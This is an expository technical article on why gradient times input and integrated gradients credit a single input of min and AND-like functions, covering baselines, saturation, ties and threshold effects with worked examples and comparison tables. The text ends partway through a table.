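# Why gradient times input and integrated gradients credit only one input of min and AND-like functions, and the saturation problem

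## Gradient scores, baselines and logical functions of two inputs

A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output. The numbers might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for how likely the photograph is to show a fireboat. Feature attribution methods try to measure how much each input contributed to a particular output, and they give each input a number called its attribution. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are two common methods. Both use the slopes of the network's output, which are quick to compute with standard software. But on some simple functions, such as the smaller of two numbers, both methods give one input all the credit, and researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

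Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a doctor who wants to see which part of an image led to a network's diagnosis. They also used the method to look for faults in networks. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required, they found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a network that screens molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite having bonds to different atoms, which led them to a flaw in the network's design. Zero attributions are important in these uses too, because a doctor who sees no credit on one region of an image will probably conclude that the region did not matter.

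### Slopes and ReLU units

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 5 at the input $(1, 3)$. The slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_1$ increases slightly and $x_2$ stays fixed. That slope is 2, and the slope in $x_2$ is 1. The gradient is the list of all the slopes, so the gradient of $f$ is $(2, 1)$ at every input.

A network's gradient usually changes from one input to another, and in many networks the reason is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. A ReLU unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

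$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

For the ReLU unit with total $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the total at $(1, 3)$ is 3, so the output is 3 and the slope in each input is 1. At $(0.2, 0.3)$ the total is $-0.5$, so the output is 0, and both slopes are 0 because a small change in either input leaves the total negative. A ReLU unit is on when its total is positive, and slopes then pass through it unchanged. It is off when its total is negative, and it then blocks them. Where the total is exactly zero, the function has a kink, meaning that it is continuous but its slope jumps.

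Networks of ReLU units thus compute functions made of straight pieces that meet at kinks. Conversely, *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a network's weights, notes that ReLU networks can exactly represent any continuous function with finitely many straight pieces. A real network can therefore contain small hand-made functions such as the minimum of two numbers.

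### From slopes to credit

With a linear model, practitioners have long multiplied each coefficient by the value of its feature to see what drove a prediction. Gradient times input carries this habit over to networks by putting the slope in the coefficient's place:

$$\text{(gradient times input)}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The fraction is the slope of $f$ with respect to input $i$ at the actual input $x$. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 3)$, the attributions are $1 \cdot 2 = 2$ and $3 \cdot 1 = 3$.

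The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, while gradient times input is used to explain how the inputs produced the current output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose total value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The second has the larger slope, so an investor should put her next dollar there. But if she has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, and most of her final capital comes from the first.

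Answering that second question requires a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing present" and from which attributions measure changes. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for image networks and a vector of zeros for each word in text networks. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which presents the attribution method DeepLIFT, call the baseline the reference, and for DNA sequences they use the background frequencies of the four letters. They also point out that gradient times input has a built-in baseline of all zeros, since $x_i$ is the change from zero. The choice of baseline matters even for the linear function. Measured from $(0, 0)$, both inputs have changed and the credits are 2 and 3. Measured from $(0, 3)$, only $x_1$ has changed, so $x_2$ gets no credit.

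Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit. Instead of taking the slope only at the actual input, the method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies that average by the input's change:

$$\text{(integrated gradients)}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how far along the line a point lies. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, the point at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so both inputs grow in proportion until they reach their actual values. The slopes of $2x_1 + x_2$ are 2 and 1 at every point, so their averages are also 2 and 1, and the attributions are again 2 and 3. For a real network, software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are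 usually enough to come within 5 percent of the integral. If the baseline is zero and the only point is the actual input, the result is gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

An attribution method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. In the example, $2 + 3 = 5 - 0$. If the function were $2x_1 + x_2 + 4$, the attributions would still be 2 and 3, because the constant adds 4 to both outputs.

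Integrated gradients is complete whenever the slopes exist at nearly every point of the line. Over any short stretch of the line, the output changes by the slope in $x_1$ times the step in $x_1$, plus the slope in $x_2$ times the step in $x_2$. These changes add up to the full difference in output, and the method credits the first term to $x_1$ and the second to $x_2$. Gradient times input is not guaranteed to be complete. Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is split between the inputs, so credits of 5 and 0 would also be complete for the linear function.

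### Ablation and the Shapley value

Two other methods don't use gradients. Ablation replaces an input with its baseline value and measures the change in output. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output of $2x_1 + x_2$ from 5 to 3, a change of 2. Setting $x_2$ to 0 instead lowers it from 5 to 2, a change of 3. Researchers also ablate components inside a network to see how the output changes without them.

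The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here, the inputs switch one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and an input's Shapley value is the amount its switch adds to the output, averaged over all possible orders. The output goes from 0 to 2 to 5 if $x_1$ switches first, and from 0 to 3 to 5 if $x_2$ does. In both orders $x_1$ adds 2 and $x_2$ adds 3, so their Shapley values are 2 and 3.

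All four methods agree here because the function is linear. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and one-at-a-time ablation coincide on every linear model. The Shapley value also matches them, because an input's contribution to a sum doesn't depend on the order in which inputs are added. The methods stop agreeing when the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. From a zero baseline, the slope in each input rises steadily from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients credits each input with $1/2$. The Shapley value is also $1/2$ each, since whichever input is added second contributes the whole output. Gradient times input uses only the final slopes and credits each input with 1, for a total of twice the output. Ablation also gives each input 1, because removing either one reduces the product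 to zero. Ancona and colleagues remark that one number per input gives too few degrees of freedom to capture what inputs do jointly. The methods differ in how they assign this joint effect to the individual inputs.

### AND, OR and their encodings

The simplest joint effects of two inputs are logical functions such as AND, which is true when both inputs are true, and OR, which is true when at least one is. A network computes something like AND if its output requires two features together, and something like OR if either feature is enough. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on an AND task, recognising DNA sequences that contain binding sites for both of two proteins. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) breaks language model circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a given task, into AND gates, OR gates and gates that add, and finds that the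 usual search methods often detect the OR gates only partially.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) offers a fairly natural standard for what an explanation of these functions should mark: all the inputs matter when an AND is true, while a single false input is enough to explain a false AND, and a single true input is enough to explain a true OR. By that standard, an explanation of a true AND that leaves out one of the inputs is incomplete.

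The standard concerns truth values, but a network computes with real numbers. With 0 for false and 1 for true, AND is a table with four entries and has no slope. To compute AND, a network must use a real-valued function that matches the table when every input is 0 or 1. Many functions do this, and each is an encoding of AND. Yang and colleagues use the minimum, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) builds AND from one ReLU unit, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The product, $x_1 x_2$, is also an encoding, although a ReLU network can only approximate it.

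| Input | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The columns are identical in the first four rows and differ in the rows below. A truth table also doesn't determine a function's slopes, which are the only information about the function that the two gradient methods use. Strictly speaking, integrated gradients are therefore defined only for specific functions that implement AND, such as the minimum, the ReLU unit and the product, and not for AND itself.

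OR can also be encoded in several ways, such as the maximum, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) states that a single ReLU unit cannot compute OR. The unit would have to output 1 at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which forces both weights to be 0 and the bias to be 1, but then it also outputs 1 at $(0, 0)$, where OR is 0. Two nested units can compute OR, as in $\text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2))$.

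Yang and colleagues list several conventions for representing true and false as numbers, including $-1$ for false and $+1$ for true. Under that convention, a baseline of zeros lies halfway between false and true. If false is 0 and true is 1, the same baseline means that both inputs are false.

Training also does not always produce the form a person would write. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines small networks trained on logical formulas, in which a unit for AND is expected to have a strongly negative bias and a unit for OR almost none. One of the networks learned a different representation of the same logical function.

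With a baseline of zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients both credit the smaller input of a minimum with the entire output. Shrikumar and colleagues called this kind of result misleading because it can obscure the relevance of both inputs. In the same year, Sundararajan and colleagues compared the result of integrated gradients with the Shapley value, which splits the credit equally, and wrote that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other. If Shrikumar and colleagues are right, the two gradient methods have a defect that could hide one input of every such AND in a network. But if Sundararajan and colleagues are right, their scores are a valid answer to one question, and problems arise only when a reader takes them as the answer to another.

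## Why min and max give all the credit to one input

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with the Shapley value with the minimum of two numbers at the input $(1, 3)$, using $(0, 0)$ as the baseline. If $x_1$ is the number of bicycle frames in a workshop and $x_2$ is the number of pairs of wheels, then $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is the number of bicycles the workshop can assemble. With one frame and three pairs of wheels, it can assemble one bicycle.

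At $(1, 3)$, a slight increase in $x_1$ raises the minimum by the same amount, while a slight increase in $x_2$ leaves it at 1. The slopes are therefore 1 and 0, so gradient times input credits $x_1$ with $1 \cdot 1 = 1$ and $x_2$ with $3 \cdot 0 = 0$.

Integrated gradients uses the average slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. The point at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is the smaller number everywhere except at the start, where both are 0. A single point doesn't affect the average, so the average slopes are also 1 and 0, and the credits are again $(1, 0)$. We call the input that alone sets the minimum, here $x_1$, the critical input (Sundararajan and colleagues call it the "critical variable").

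For the maximum, both methods give all the credit to the larger input. The maximum's slopes are 0 and 1 at $(1, 3)$ and along the line from the baseline, so the credits are $(0, 3)$.

One of any two numbers is the minimum and the other is the maximum, so $\min(x_1, x_2) + \max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$. The slopes of a sum are the sums of the slopes, so the credits for the minimum and the maximum must add up to the credits for $x_1 + x_2$, and they do, since $(1, 0) + (0, 3) = (1, 3)$. If any attribution method that adds up in this way and gives $(1, 3)$ for the sum also gives the larger input some credit for the minimum, it must give that input less credit for the maximum. The Shapley value, for example, gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the minimum and $(0.5, 2.5)$ for the maximum.

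With more than two inputs, the smallest still gets all the credit for a minimum, and the largest gets all the credit for a maximum. Many image networks compute maxima in max pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch.

### The minimum as a ReLU network

Shrikumar and colleagues build the minimum from a single ReLU unit. The unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and the network subtracts this excess from $x_1$:

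$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At $(1, 3)$ the unit's total is $-2$, so the unit is off and the output is $x_1$. At $(3, 1)$ the total is 2, so the unit is on and the output is $3 - 2 = 1$.

In the second case, $(3, 1)$, $x_1$ gets no credit because its two effects on the output cancel. It affects the output directly, with a slope of 1, and through the unit, with a slope of $-1$. But the network is using $x_1$ on both routes, and if a researcher ablates the unit by setting its output to 0, the network's output goes from 1 to 3. A zero attribution to an input therefore doesn't imply that the network ignores that input.

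### Why averaging along the line changes nothing

The two methods agree on the minimum and the maximum because both functions scale with their inputs. Twice as many frames and twice as many pairs of wheels make twice as many bicycles. In symbols, $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for every positive number $\alpha$. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input for any function with this property.

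The proof is short. Take the slope in $x_i$ of both sides of $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$. On the left, a small step in $x_i$ moves the point $\alpha x$ by $\alpha$ times that step, so the slope is $\alpha$ times the slope of $F$ at $\alpha x$. On the right, it is $\alpha$ times the slope of $F$ at $x$. Dividing by $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

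The slope is thus the same at every point on the line from zero to $x$, so its average along the line equals its value at $x$.

Hesse and colleagues also cover functions that grow with a power of the scale, $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$ with $k \geq 1$. The slope at $\alpha x$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the slope at $x$, and the average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/k$, so

$$\text{(integrated gradients)}_i = \frac{1}{k} \, x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

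The product $x_1 x_2$ has $k = 2$, because doubling both inputs quadruples it. Integrated gradients therefore gave each input half as much credit as gradient times input did.

Every ReLU network without bias terms has the scaling property with $k = 1$. If all the inputs of a layer double, each weighted sum doubles, and $\text{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so the layer's outputs double. The same is true of each later layer and of max pooling. A bias can break this property because it stays the same when the inputs double. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 at $(1, 1)$ but 3 at $(2, 2)$.

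Ancona and colleagues proved several similar equivalences, but their proof for integrated gradients covers only models that behave linearly, so it does not establish this result. For ReLU networks without biases, again with a zero baseline, they show that gradient times input equals the simpler version of DeepLIFT. Combined with the result above, this implies that all three methods agree on such networks. Shrikumar and colleagues indeed found that the simpler version of DeepLIFT assigns the whole minimum to the smaller input, and they added a second rule to DeepLIFT to avoid this.

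Since integrated gradients is complete, gradient times input must be complete as well wherever the two agree. The output of a ReLU network without biases is therefore the sum of each input times its slope:

$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a ReLU network without biases, the output is zero wherever all the slopes are zero. So a positive output can saturate in every input at once only if the network has a bias.

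Hesse and colleagues used the equivalence by removing the biases from ordinary networks, so that one gradient calculation could replace the many that integrated gradients normally needs. They describe the effect on accuracy in two application areas as surprisingly minor. But most networks in use have biases, and on those the two methods can differ. The minimum itself needs no bias, but a network may apply it to two internal values that earlier layers computed with biases. These values need not grow in proportion to the inputs, so the one that is smaller near the baseline may be larger at the actual input.

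### Lines that cross the kink

Gradient times input gives an input no credit if the function's slope with respect to that input is zero at the actual input values. Integrated gradients gives it no credit only if the slope averages to zero over the whole line from the baseline to those values. Since the slopes of the minimum are never negative, the slope must then be zero at almost every point on the line.

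A different baseline shows the difference. Keep the input $(1, 3)$ and move the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0)$. The point at $\alpha$ is now $(0.5 + 0.5\alpha, \; 3\alpha)$. At the start $x_2$ is the smaller number, and it catches up with $x_1$ at $\alpha = 0.2$, where both are 0.6. The slopes are $(0, 1)$ on the first fifth of the line and $(1, 0)$ on the rest. Their averages are 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, and the inputs change by 0.5 and 3, so the credits are

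$$0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 3 \cdot 0.2 = 0.6$$

They add up to 1, as completeness requires. The larger input now gets more than half the credit, even though its slope at $(1, 3)$ is zero. So integrated gradients does not always give all the credit to the critical input. It does so when that input is the smaller one all the way along the line, which is always the case when the two inputs have equal values in the baseline but different values in the actual input.

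This calculation is exact because the slopes are constant between kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same fact to calculate integrated gradients exactly for whole ReLU networks. Its algorithm finds where the line crosses from one straight piece of the function to the next, and then needs only one gradient in each piece. The usual approximation samples evenly spaced points instead, and it can miss a short piece. With four points, at $\alpha = 0.25$, $0.5$, $0.75$ and $1$, all the samples fall after the crossing at 0.2, and the estimated credits are 0.5 and 0, which total 0.5 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total for this reason, and to use more points if it is wrong.

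### The jump where the inputs are equal

With the baseline back at $(0, 0)$, suppose that $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1. At $(0.9, 1)$ the smaller input is $x_1$, and the credits are $(0.9, 0)$. At $(1.1, 1)$ the smaller input is $x_2$, and the credits are $(0, 1)$. All the credit has moved from $x_1$ to $x_2$, even though only $x_1$ changed and the output rose by 0.1.

The change is a jump, so it doesn't shrink as the steps get smaller. Between $(0.999, 1)$ and $(1.001, 1)$, the credit of $x_1$ falls by 0.999 over a step of 0.002, about 500 times the size of the step. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. The minimum is Lipschitz continuous, but the credits that integrated gradients assigns to its inputs are not.

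Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove a general result about this. When a network contains ReLU units or maxima, its integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz continuous. When the network's gradient is itself Lipschitz continuous, the attributions are too, and the attribution of input $i$ changes by at most

$$M + \frac{w_i}{2} L$$

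times the change in the inputs. Here $M$ is the largest size of the slope in that input, $w_i$ is the width of the input's range, and $L$ is the fixed multiple for the gradient. The product $x_1 x_2$ satisfies this condition. For inputs between 0 and 2, $M$ is 2, $w_i$ is 2 and $L$ is 1, so the limit is 3. Between $(0.9, 1)$ and $(1.1, 1)$ the credits for the product go from $(0.45, 0.45)$ to $(0.55, 0.55)$, a change of 0.1 over a step of 0.2. The minimum has no such limit, because its gradient switches from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ at the kink.

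Averaging over many points doesn't smooth out the switch here, because a line from $(0, 0)$ never crosses from one side of the kink to the other. When $x_1$ passes 1, the entire line moves across at once. With the baseline $(0.5, 0)$, the credits change continuously. They are about $(0.07, 0.83)$ at $(0.9, 1)$ and approach $(0, 1)$ as $x_1$ approaches 1, because the part of the line where $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ shrinks to nothing. Integrated gradients therefore has the jump only with baselines that give both inputs the same value. Such baselines are common in practice and include black images and vectors of zeros. Gradient times input always has the jump, because it uses only the slopes at the actual input.

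Shrikumar and colleagues also object to sudden jumps in attributions, but their example is a unit with a bias, which switches on when its input crosses a threshold. Integrated gradients removes that jump, as they acknowledge, but not the jump at $x_1 = x_2$.

### Ties

At the input $(1, 1)$ the two numbers are equal. If 1 means true and the baseline is all zeros, this is also the case where both inputs of an AND are true.

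The line from the baseline consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, all of which lie on the kink. Increasing $x_1$ from such a point leaves the minimum unchanged, which suggests a slope of 0, but decreasing $x_1$ lowers the minimum by the same amount, which suggests a slope of 1. The minimum therefore has no single slope in $x_1$ or $x_2$ at these points. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, make the same observation about the maximum. Integrated gradients has no slopes to average on this line, so its value is undefined. Lundstrom and colleagues rule out this case by requiring in their definition that the slopes exist at almost every point of the path.

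Exact ties are rare between measured quantities such as temperatures but common between truth values. At $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ the minimum is 0, as it is at the baseline, and both inputs get zero credit. At $(0, 0)$ nothing has changed from the baseline. Only the $(1, 1)$ row of the truth table has any credit to divide, and integrated gradients is undefined there. The result that the smaller input gets all the credit therefore applies to graded inputs such as $(1, 3)$, but not to an AND of two inputs that are both exactly 1.

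Ties also affect the proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that integrated gradients is complete for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points without a gradient have zero volume. The minimum meets this condition because its kink is a line in the plane, which has no area. But the path from the baseline to $(1, 1)$ lies entirely on that line, where the gradient is undefined. Lerma and Lucas point out a second gap in the statement. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give a credit of 0 for a change of 1.

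Lerma and Lucas close both gaps by requiring the function to be Lipschitz continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point of the path. The first requirement excludes Cantor's staircase. Under these conditions, completeness holds for the minimum at $(1, 3)$, $(0.9, 1)$ and $(1.1, 1)$, and only the tie is not covered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for all inputs and baselines at once. In this version, integrated gradients is complete if each model is either continuously differentiable everywhere, or Lipschitz continuous on an open set of inputs and differentiable at almost every point of the line between any two of them. The minimum fails this stricter test because it is not differentiable anywhere on the line between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Other ReLU functions with a straight kink fail it in the same way, since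 a line between two points of the kink can run along it.

### What software returns at a tie

A program that calculates integrated gradients will still return an answer at $(1, 1)$. It works backwards through the network's operations, and at each kink it uses whatever slope its programmers chose. Suppose they chose 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero. In $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the input to ReLU is zero all along the line, so only the first $x_1$ term contributes to the gradient, and the credits are $(1, 0)$. But the minimum can equally be written as $x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which gives credits of $(0, 1)$.

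The table shows the credits at $(1, 1)$ for these two networks and for their average, under three choices of the slope at zero.

| Network for the minimum | Slope 0 | Slope 1/2 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| $x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
| Average of the two | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

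All three networks have the same output at every input. Sundararajan and colleagues list implementation invariance as one requirement for attribution methods, meaning that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical attributions. They argue that integrated gradients meets this requirement because it depends only on the function's gradients. At a tie the function has no gradient, so the argument doesn't apply, and the credits can depend on how the network is written.

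The usual safeguards don't help. The credits add up to 1 in every cell of the table, so checking the total reveals no error, and taking more points along the line only adds more ties. A library with a built-in minimum also needs a rule for ties, and checking the total would detect only some bad rules. It would detect a rule that passed a slope of 1 to both inputs, because the credits $(1, 1)$ would add up to 2, but not a rule that always favoured the first input.

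There is a good case for splitting the credit equally at a tie. Sundararajan and colleagues ask that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values receive equal attributions, and completeness then leaves only $(1/2, 1/2)$. Smoothing gives the same answer, because if we round off the kink in a way that treats both inputs alike, the slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal everywhere on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The credits are then equal too, however slight the rounding. But for the exact minimum, the equal split would apply only at the tie. At $(0.999, 1)$ the credits are $(0.999, 0)$, and a reader who saw only those numbers would conclude that the second input contributed nothing.

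## Saturation, thresholds and the different ways to build AND and OR

An input can also get no credit because the output no longer changes with it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1. Beyond 1 the unit is off and the output stays at 1. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, and $x$ causes all of that change. But the slope at 2 is 0, so gradient times input credits $x$ with $2 \cdot 0 = 0$. The output has saturated, meaning that small changes in $x$ no longer affect it, even though $x$ raised it from 0 to 1.

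Integrated gradients also uses the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. The point at $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$, so the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is $1/2$, and the credit is $2 \cdot 1/2 = 1$. Completeness alone gives this answer, since the only input must receive the whole change in output.

### Saturation with two inputs

With two inputs, ablating one at a time can also miss their contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues use the network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, whose output equals $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $(1, 1)$ both slopes are 0, so gradient times input gives $(0, 0)$. Setting either input to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1 and ablating one input at a time also gives $(0, 0)$. Ablating both lowers the output to 0.

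On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ the sum is $2\alpha$, so both slopes are 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Integrated gradients therefore credits each input with $1/2$. The network computes OR, and these credits show that the two inputs together produced the output, but they don't predict the effect of removing one. Ablation measures that effect directly, and removing $x_1$ leaves the output at 1 rather than halving it.

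Many network units compute some function of a weighted sum, $g(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$. The slope of the output in each input is that input's weight times the slope of $g$. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients therefore divides the change in output in proportion to $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$, whatever the shape of $g$. The split is equal here because these two terms are equal.

A function can saturate without being perfectly flat. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it is almost flat when $z$ is far from 0. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, considers $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros, where the output is 0.5. At $(100, 0)$ the output is practically 1, and DeepLIFT credits $x_1$ with the increase of 0.5. At $(100, 100)$ the output is still practically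 1, but the credit of $x_1$ halves to 0.25 because $x_2$, a redundant input, gets the other 0.25. Integrated gradients gives the same credits in both cases, by the rule for weighted sums.

To avoid this, they recommend attributing the sum before the sigmoid, which gives $x_1$ a credit of 100 in both cases. Gradient times input then works too, because the slope of the sum is 1. But this only helps if the saturation is in the last step of the network. In another of their examples, a ReLU unit inside the network is on at the baseline and off at the actual input. Turning the unit off lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, but both inputs have a slope of 0 at the actual input, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the change.

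### Units that have just switched on

Gradient times input can also give far too much credit. Shrikumar and colleagues use a ReLU unit with a bias of $-10$, $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$ the unit is off, and $x$ gets no credit. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so $x$ gets a credit of 10.1, about a hundred times the output. This jump in credit is the threshold effect. The scores add up to the output only if the bias gets its own credit of $-10$, which a map of input attributions cannot show.

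Integrated gradients gives $x$ a credit of 0.1. The slope is 1 only on the part of the line beyond 10, which is about 1 percent of its length, and that fraction times 10.1 is 0.1. As $x$ passes 10, the credit grows from zero along with the output.

With a limited number of points, however, some of the jump comes back. Suppose software averages the slope at 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the actual input. Just above the threshold, only that last point has a slope of 1, so the average is $1/20$ and the credit is about 0.5. With 300 points, the credit is about 0.03. Checking the total would reveal the error.

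Saturation and the threshold effect have a common explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that gradient times input estimates how much the output would fall if an input were set to zero, assuming the function is linear. At $x = 2$ in the first example, the gradient is zero, so the estimated fall is 0, while the actual fall is 1. For the unit with a bias of $-10$, the estimated fall is 10.1, but the output can only fall by 0.1.

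### AND and OR when both inputs are 1

The table shows the results of the methods for three encodings of AND and two of OR, at the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. The sigmoid only approximates AND, since it outputs 0.993 when both inputs are 1 and 0.007 when only one is. The table leaves out the minimum and the maximum because their two inputs are tied at $(1, 1)$.

| Function | Logic | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
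|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | AND | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | AND | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| $\sigma(10(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5))$ | AND | (0.066, 0.066) | (0.497, 0.497) | (0.987, 0.987) |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | OR | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | OR | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

In four of the five rows, gradient times input matches ablation exactly. Credits of $(1, 1)$ total twice the output, but they correctly predict the effect of removing either input of the AND. The exception is the sigmoid, which has almost levelled off at $(1, 1)$. Its slopes there are close to zero, so the credits look more like those of an OR. Replacing the factor 10 with 20 brings the sigmoid closer to the truth table of AND, but gradient times input then gives each input only about 0.0009.

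The rows for OR mirror the first two rows for AND. The function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ is the sum of the inputs minus the first encoding of AND, and for nonnegative inputs, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is the sum minus the second. The sum earns credits of $(1, 1)$, so any AND that also earns $(1, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0)$ for the corresponding OR. Gradient times input thus gives these ANDs too much total credit for the same reason that it gives the corresponding ORs too little.

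Fuzzy logic used these functions long before anyone computed attributions for them. It allows statements to be partly true, representing truth as a number from 0 to 1, so it needs versions of AND and OR that work on such numbers. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) list the product, the minimum and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ among the common choices for AND. They study the use of such functions in training neural networks, which also depends on slopes, and find many of the functions highly unsuitable.

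Flat regions are one difficulty, because gradient times input gives no credit to any input there, and they can be large. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the AND $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is flat on the half of the square where the sum is below 1, and the OR $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is flat on the other half. The OR is flat on a larger share of the input space when it has more inputs. With three, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$ is flat on five sixths of the cube.

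### Three versions of AND with the same output

Integrated gradients gave nearly identical credits for all three versions of AND in the table because the inputs were equal and had interchangeable roles, so an equal split was the only possible result. This agreement is therefore not evidence that the method measures the logic. Unequal inputs provide a better test.

At $(1, 0.5)$ the product, the ReLU unit and the minimum all equal 0.5. All three are fuzzy ANDs, which van Krieken and colleagues define so that combining 1 with any value $a$ gives $a$. They all give 0 whenever either input is 0. They therefore agree at the baseline, at the actual input, and at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, where only one input has switched from its baseline to its actual value.

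| Function | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Ablation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.17) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
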